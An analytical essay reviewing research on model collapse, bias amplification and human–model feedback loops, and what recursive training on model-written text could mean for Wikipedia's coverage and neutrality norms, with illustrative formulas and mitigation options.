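A count of how neutral articles sound could not distinguish a norm that has hardened from one that has changed. Attribution makes a better test, because NPOV tells editors to attribute disputed claims and to state settled ones as plain facts. Suppose researchers measure how often articles attribute each kind of claim, and measure again after several training generations. These invented figures show what each outcome would look like:

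| | Disputed claims attributed | Settled claims attributed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% |
| Norm entrenched | 98% | 2% |
| Norm shifted | 98% | 60% |
| Norm worn away | 50% | 50% |

An entrenched norm has fewer exceptions and persists even when people want to change it. If Wikipedia's editors adopted a new rule and articles kept following the old one, that would be strong evidence of entrenchment. If the norm of attributing disputed claims shifted, articles would still attribute those claims, but they would also attribute most settled ones. Volunteers who clean up model-written text already complain of too much attribution. If the norm wore away, an article's wording would no longer depend on whether anyone disputes the claim.

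Researchers would also need a comparison group of articles written only by people, because editors change their practice even without models. For example, articles became firmer about pseudoscience when editors began to interpret the policies differently. Researchers would also need to measure coverage, framing and rules of evidence separately, because an encyclopedia could lose half its articles on villages and still attribute every disputed claim correctly.

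### Why rare subjects would go first

The best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this generated text, which was the same size as the original collection, and so on for nine generations.

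Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. For models trained only on generated text, perplexity on real articles was 20 to 28 points worse. The first model continued the start of a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled paragraph about architecture. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

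Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. In its early stage a model loses rare content, and in its late stage its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original text. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives a simple formula for the early stage. If a word makes up a share *p* of the text, and a model generates M new words at the same rates, the chance that the word never appears is:

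P(absent) = (1 − p)^M

The same arithmetic applies to subjects. Suppose one sentence in 100 is about large dams and one in 1,000 is about small weirs. If a model writes 1,000 new sentences, the chance that none mentions a large dam is about 0.004%, but for weirs it is 37%. On average, the share of sentences about weirs stays the same, but if the next model trains only on the new sentences, a subject that drops to zero can't come back.

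Chance losses of this kind threaten Wikipedia's coverage much more than its framing. Thousands of articles attribute disputed claims to named parties, so a large sample of model-written articles would almost always include examples of the practice. But the weir upstream of the Hesk Dam might have only one paragraph in the whole collection, which a sample could easily miss.

The speed of collapse in such experiments also depends on technical choices. Shumailov and colleagues had their model search for highly probable continuations, which already favours common wording. *Break Step* (2026) examines another choice, the random numbers that determine which word a model picks. All seven models tested quickly lost diversity when every generation reused the same random numbers, but kept it when each generation used fresh ones. Repeated training alone therefore did not cause the fast loss, though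 it may still cause a slow one.

### Keeping the human text

Collapse is much milder when some of the original text stays in the training data. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the real articles into every generation, performance fell only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories, then used each generation of models to produce training stories for the next. When the generated stories replaced the earlier ones, each generation predicted real test stories worse than the last. When they were added to the earlier ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

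They explain the difference with a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every generation replaces the data, each adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, the original data and all the earlier rounds dilute each new round's error:

error with replacement ∝ 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n

error with accumulation ∝ 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

After 100 generations the first sum is 100, but the second is still below 1.65. Generating more text is not enough to prevent the decline. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the old stories with an ever-larger set of generated ones, performance still declined, though more slowly.

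Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. But not all online text enters training sets. Developers now often filter for pages that read like good chatbot answers, which could favour model-written pages over human-written ones.

Accumulation also has drawbacks. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which accumulating synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. The stories are also an odd stand-in for human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of them. The story experiment shows that keeping the original data protects later models, whether or not people wrote that data.

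*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. It also found that the model collapsed without new real data but stayed stable with a modest supply of it.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran longer chains of 20 generations on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation they added a mixture of model-written and fresh human text to a growing pool. In one collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one-sixteenth of the added text came from models. The losses grew with the models' share and levelled off when it reached about half. For Wikipedia paragraphs, the losses were largest at intermediate shares, not the highest. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suspect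 that the models' own habits interact with the human text.

Their most relevant result for Wikipedia comes from models trained on all three sites together. They looked for properties of the human text, such as its variety, that predicted how much the generated text would deteriorate. Of 21 statistically significant relationships, only three linked one site's text to another's. Large numbers of bad model-written tweets might therefore do little harm to a model's encyclopedic prose, and Wikipedia could influence that prose more than its tiny share of the training data suggests.

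### Experiments that measured values

The collapse experiments mostly measured whether text was fluent, varied or easy to predict. A model's articles could keep those qualities while their political or other slant changed.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They trained each later model on articles generated by the one before it, then used a classifier to label the generated articles by political leaning.

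Even before training on the balanced human articles, GPT-2 produced few left-leaning articles, with 46.8% labelled right-leaning and 47.9% centrist. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7% after that training and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. In one example, about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the original article referred to "undocumented" immigrants, but the generated versions called them "illegal" from the start. The generated versions also lost the original's account of Trump's electoral motives.

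Keeping a random 10% of the human articles in each round lowered the right-leaning share to 41.9% in the tenth generation, and accumulating all the data lowered it to 42.7%. Both shares are still above the one-third that would be balanced, but far below the peak.

The classifier's labels are doubtful for later generations, because it was trained on real news and may not label a page of repeated slogans meaningfully. GPT-2 always chose its continuations deterministically, which encourages repetition, and without human text the articles ended up largely incoherent. Perplexity was not a reliable measure of quality either, because it improved as the text got worse.

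Wang and colleagues report that keeping human text in the training data did not prevent what they call bias amplification in a second experiment, which started from centrist articles only. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations, although text quality held up. But all the human articles in this experiment came from centrist outlets, so a model that matched them perfectly would score 100%. The model was therefore getting closer to the slant of its human articles, and had not exceeded it. This suggests that keeping human-written Wikipedia articles in the training data would also preserve whatever slant they have.

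They also looked for separate causes of bias and collapse inside the model. Of 9,216 internal units, 3,243 changed with political leaning, 1,033 changed with text quality, and 389 changed with both. They take the small overlap as a sign of distinct mechanisms. But if the two groups were unrelated, about 364 units would fall in both by chance, so the overlap shows only that the groups have no special connection.

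Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender, using 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on biographies that it had written itself, for five rounds. After each round, the model had to choose the right profession for real people. The bias measure compares its success with men and women:

gap = average over professions of (success rate for men − success rate for women)²

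The gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 when the model completed the openings of human biographies. The changes often followed stereotypes. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary signs of collapse appear. The first round's results support this, because the gap rose to 15.8 while scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the fifth round, though, that score had fallen from 42 to 32. The reported improvement in perplexity is less reassuring than it sounds, because they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is usually easier to predict.

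Bias rose and then fell when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the knowledge score had fallen to 24.6, about what guessing would produce, so the bias may have fallen mainly because the model had become less capable.

Kovač and colleagues tested political lean with tweets by US senators, varying the share of left-wing tweets in the human data. Extreme leans in either direction weakened over the generations. A moderately left-wing lean grew stronger, and a moderately right-wing one became left-wing. These results would all follow if every chain moved towards the same moderately left-wing position. Such a shift resembles what a model with preferences of its own would do to an encyclopedia.

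The share of politically neutral tweets also rose, while extreme ones became rarer. A neutral tweet is only one that takes no strong side, so this doesn't show NPOV spreading by itself. An article that avoided all strong statements would misrepresent a subject that reliable sources strongly criticize.

In these experiments, GPT-2 moved right and the newer models moved towards the moderate left, so repeated training doesn't seem to push models in any one political direction. The result depends on the starting model, the human text and how the text is generated.

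### Editors as a filter

In most of these experiments, whatever the model wrote went into the next training set, whereas Wikipedia's editors delete some of what they receive. Riis uses "drift" for the random loss of rare forms and "selection" for the effect of choosing what to publish. He proves results about both for simple models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words.

Riis proves, for an idealised case, that the effect of repeated training depends on how text is selected for publication. If the published text merely reflects what the models typically produce, it loses any structure that a model with a short memory could not reproduce. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, deeper structure can survive indefinitely. Real language models are far more complicated than this idealised case.

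The effect of Wikipedia's rules would depend on how carefully reviewers apply them. Reviewers who check a claim against its cited source select for correctness, but those who keep a paragraph because it sounds like Wikipedia select for what is already common, and models are very good at sounding like Wikipedia. Riis warns that filters on open-ended prose may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Careful checking would then protect the norms, while quick checking would entrench Wikipedia's style and weaken its rules of evidence.

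A filter can also reduce variety. Riis trained a simple model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and removed continuations that would soon lead to word sequences that were not in its training text. The filtered text stayed closer to Doyle's longer phrases but became more repetitive.

### Lock-in between people and models

Beliefs can also circulate between models and the people who use them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. A model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. People treat the answer as independent confirmation and become more confident. The model then learns from their increased confidence, so both the model and the people count the same evidence several times.

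They put this in a mathematical model with one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. People keep making their own noisy but honest measurements throughout. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

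With 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1. Below that threshold, everybody eventually finds the right answer. But the people in this model never notice that the adviser has been listening to them, and they don't reduce their trust as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that real people do reduce their trust as the group grows, and that fact-checking also works against lock-in.

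They then used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people and an adviser. The simulated people started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, their opinions converged near one extreme, though some individual statements became more hedged along the way. The same model simulated everyone, so some of the agreement may come from its own tendencies.

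The evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations in WildChat. The analysis measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, especially concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

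That timing fits the hypothesis, but other explanations remain. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. Messages also show what people want to discuss, which may differ from what they believe.

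Across all this work, values have received less attention than text quality, and nobody has measured rules of evidence:

| Study | Text used | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | Text quality |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Children's stories | Text quality |
| *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* | Wikipedia articles | Text quality |
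| *Break Step* | Models' own continuations | Diversity |
| Kovač and colleagues | Tweets, Reddit posts, Wikipedia paragraphs | Quality and diversity; political lean for senators' tweets only |
| Wang and colleagues | US news | Text quality and political leaning |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Biographies | Knowledge and gender bias |
| Qiu and colleagues | Simulated debates, chatbot conversations | Beliefs, and diversity of users' concepts (no retraining) |

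### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how the pieces could fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Let *b* be the average slant of an encyclopedia's articles on some subject. Zero means that they match their sources, and 1 is the slant that models add when they write. In the next round, people and models each contribute their share:

b′ = (1 − p)h + p(m + d)

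m = wb + (1 − w)c

Here *p* is the share of text that models write, *h* is the human editors' slant, *m* is the slant that a model has learned, and *d* is what it adds in writing. The model learned its slant partly from the encyclopedia, which has weight *w*, and partly from everything else, which has slant *c*. Eventually the slant stops changing, so b′ equals b. Solving for b gives:

b = [(1 − p)h + p(1 − w)c + pd] / (1 − pw)

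Suppose that human editors and the rest of the training data have no slant (h = c = 0) and that d = 1. The "No feedback" column below assumes that models learn nothing from the encyclopedia. In the last column, the rest of the web takes on the same slant as the encyclopedia, so c always equals b:

| Model-written share (p) | No feedback (w = 0) | Some feedback (w = 0.2) | Whole web follows |
|---|---|---|---|
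| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 9.00 |

When models write 5% of the text, nearly all the slant comes from what they add directly, and it would be there even if no later model trained on the articles. Wikipedia is presumably in this position now, given the estimates of how much of it models have written. Grokipedia, where a model writes nearly everything, belongs at or below the bottom of the table.

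Even at 90%, some feedback raises the slant only from 0.90 to 1.10, and it gets within 1% of its final value after three rounds. The last column is alarming because, once model-written text also shapes the rest of the web, only the few remaining human writers hold the slant down. The right weight for Wikipedia is uncertain. It could be close to zero for a famous subject in English and well above a half in a language where Wikipedia supplies most of the text.

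The same formula can describe entrenchment. Suppose models add no slant (d = 0), and human editors change a norm, moving their own position from 0 to 1 while the rest of the web stays at 0. If models write 5% of the text, the encyclopedia moves to 0.96. If they write 90%, it moves to only 0.12, so even a better rule would have only about an eighth of its full effect.

The calculation follows an average, so it can't show rare subjects disappearing or a norm wearing away. It treats the model-written share as fixed, although editors delete some of that text and might delete more if they noticed a slant. It also leaves out post-training, which could reduce or reverse what models add. Its least realistic assumption is probably that *h* never changes in response to the models.

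### The route through readers and editors

*Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes a closed training loop from an open social one, in which a person or institution decides whether each machine-made phrase or idea survives. Through the social loop, people can carry models' habits into Wikipedia even if no developer ever retrains a model on it.

An editor can ask a chatbot which views on a dispute matter and then write the paragraph by hand. This complies with English Wikipedia's ban on model-written text and leaves no trace for other editors to find. If editors in the illustration take a tenth of their slant from chatbots' answers, and models still write 5% of the articles, the final slant triples from 0.05 to 0.15. Consulting models can therefore affect the slant more than pasting their text does.

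Model-written sources add a second path. Suppose a chatbot has learned from Wikipedia that fisheries studies blame the Hesk Dam. A reporter asks the chatbot, publishes the answer without saying where it came from, and an editor adds the report to the article as further support. The article now has an extra source but no extra evidence, which is the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe. Wikipedia's editors don't accept Wikipedia as a source for its own articles, partly to prevent such circular sourcing, but they can't apply that rule when they can't see where the reporter got the claim.

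Chatbots may also leave fewer people to correct such mistakes. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* found that page views on the English edition fell slightly from 2024 in some scientific subjects. Views of the highest-rated articles also fell in several languages, most sharply in Spanish. The paper could not establish whether language models caused these declines, and an earlier study with data up to January 2024 had different findings.

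Fewer readers could mean fewer new editors, because people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it. If people write 95 articles for every five that models write, the models' share is 5%. If human output then halves, the models' share rises to 9.5%, even though they write no more than before. Page views alone can't show that human output is falling, and human editing has increased on biographies that also exist on Grokipedia.

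### What could weaken the loop

Developers can train on a dated copy of Wikipedia from before language models were widely used. Shumailov and colleagues argue that access to such text will become more valuable, and they worry that companies that collected the web early will have an advantage. That worry applies less to Wikipedia, because anyone can obtain its old versions. Olmo 3 was trained on a copy from March 2023, which is early enough to contain very little model-written text.

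An old copy, however, lacks later news and corrections, as well as the women's biographies that volunteers have added since. A developer who kept relying on it would entrench the norms Wikipedia had when the copy was made. Mixing old and new copies avoids some of this, and the experiments suggest that even a tenth of original text helps. But Wang and colleagues note that storing and reusing all earlier data becomes expensive for large models.

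Wikipedia's revision histories record which account made each change and when, so a developer could choose training text more finely, taking current facts from recent edits but giving more weight to sentences that many editors have read and kept. Training on the changes themselves might also teach a model how editors fix a biased sentence. Riis points out that filters which keep only finished work remove failed attempts a learner could use.

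This requires far more processing than downloading the current articles, because someone has to trace each sentence through years of moves and rewrites. A sentence can also survive because nobody has looked at it. The weir's article might have an unchanged paragraph from 2024 that no person has ever checked, and the paragraph's age would make it look trustworthy.

If texts were labelled as human-written or model-written, developers could directly limit the model-written share of their training data. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share the information needed to trace model-written text. Commercial rivals have little reason to do so unless they all benefit, and a label doesn't help if a person retypes a model's answer. Wikipedia's ban also discourages disclosure, because an editor who admitted using a model would risk having the text deleted.

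Developers could instead use detectors to label text, but detectors make mistakes. Brooks and colleagues found that, among articles from before March 2022, detectors tended to rate those with more edits as slightly more likely to be machine-written. The relationship was weak, but a developer who removed every flagged article might lose some of the ones people had worked on most.

Human review deals with the problem before the text reaches a training set. Developers could make better use of that work by leaving out articles that carry warnings from moderators or bots, though they would also lose some poorly referenced human writing.

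Review takes up a lot of volunteers' time. Companies that train on Wikipedia could pay for some of the checking, but paid reviewers would then influence articles that volunteers have always controlled. Payment would also help least in the editions with the greatest need, such as the Greenlandic one, which had hardly any reviewers who could read its articles.
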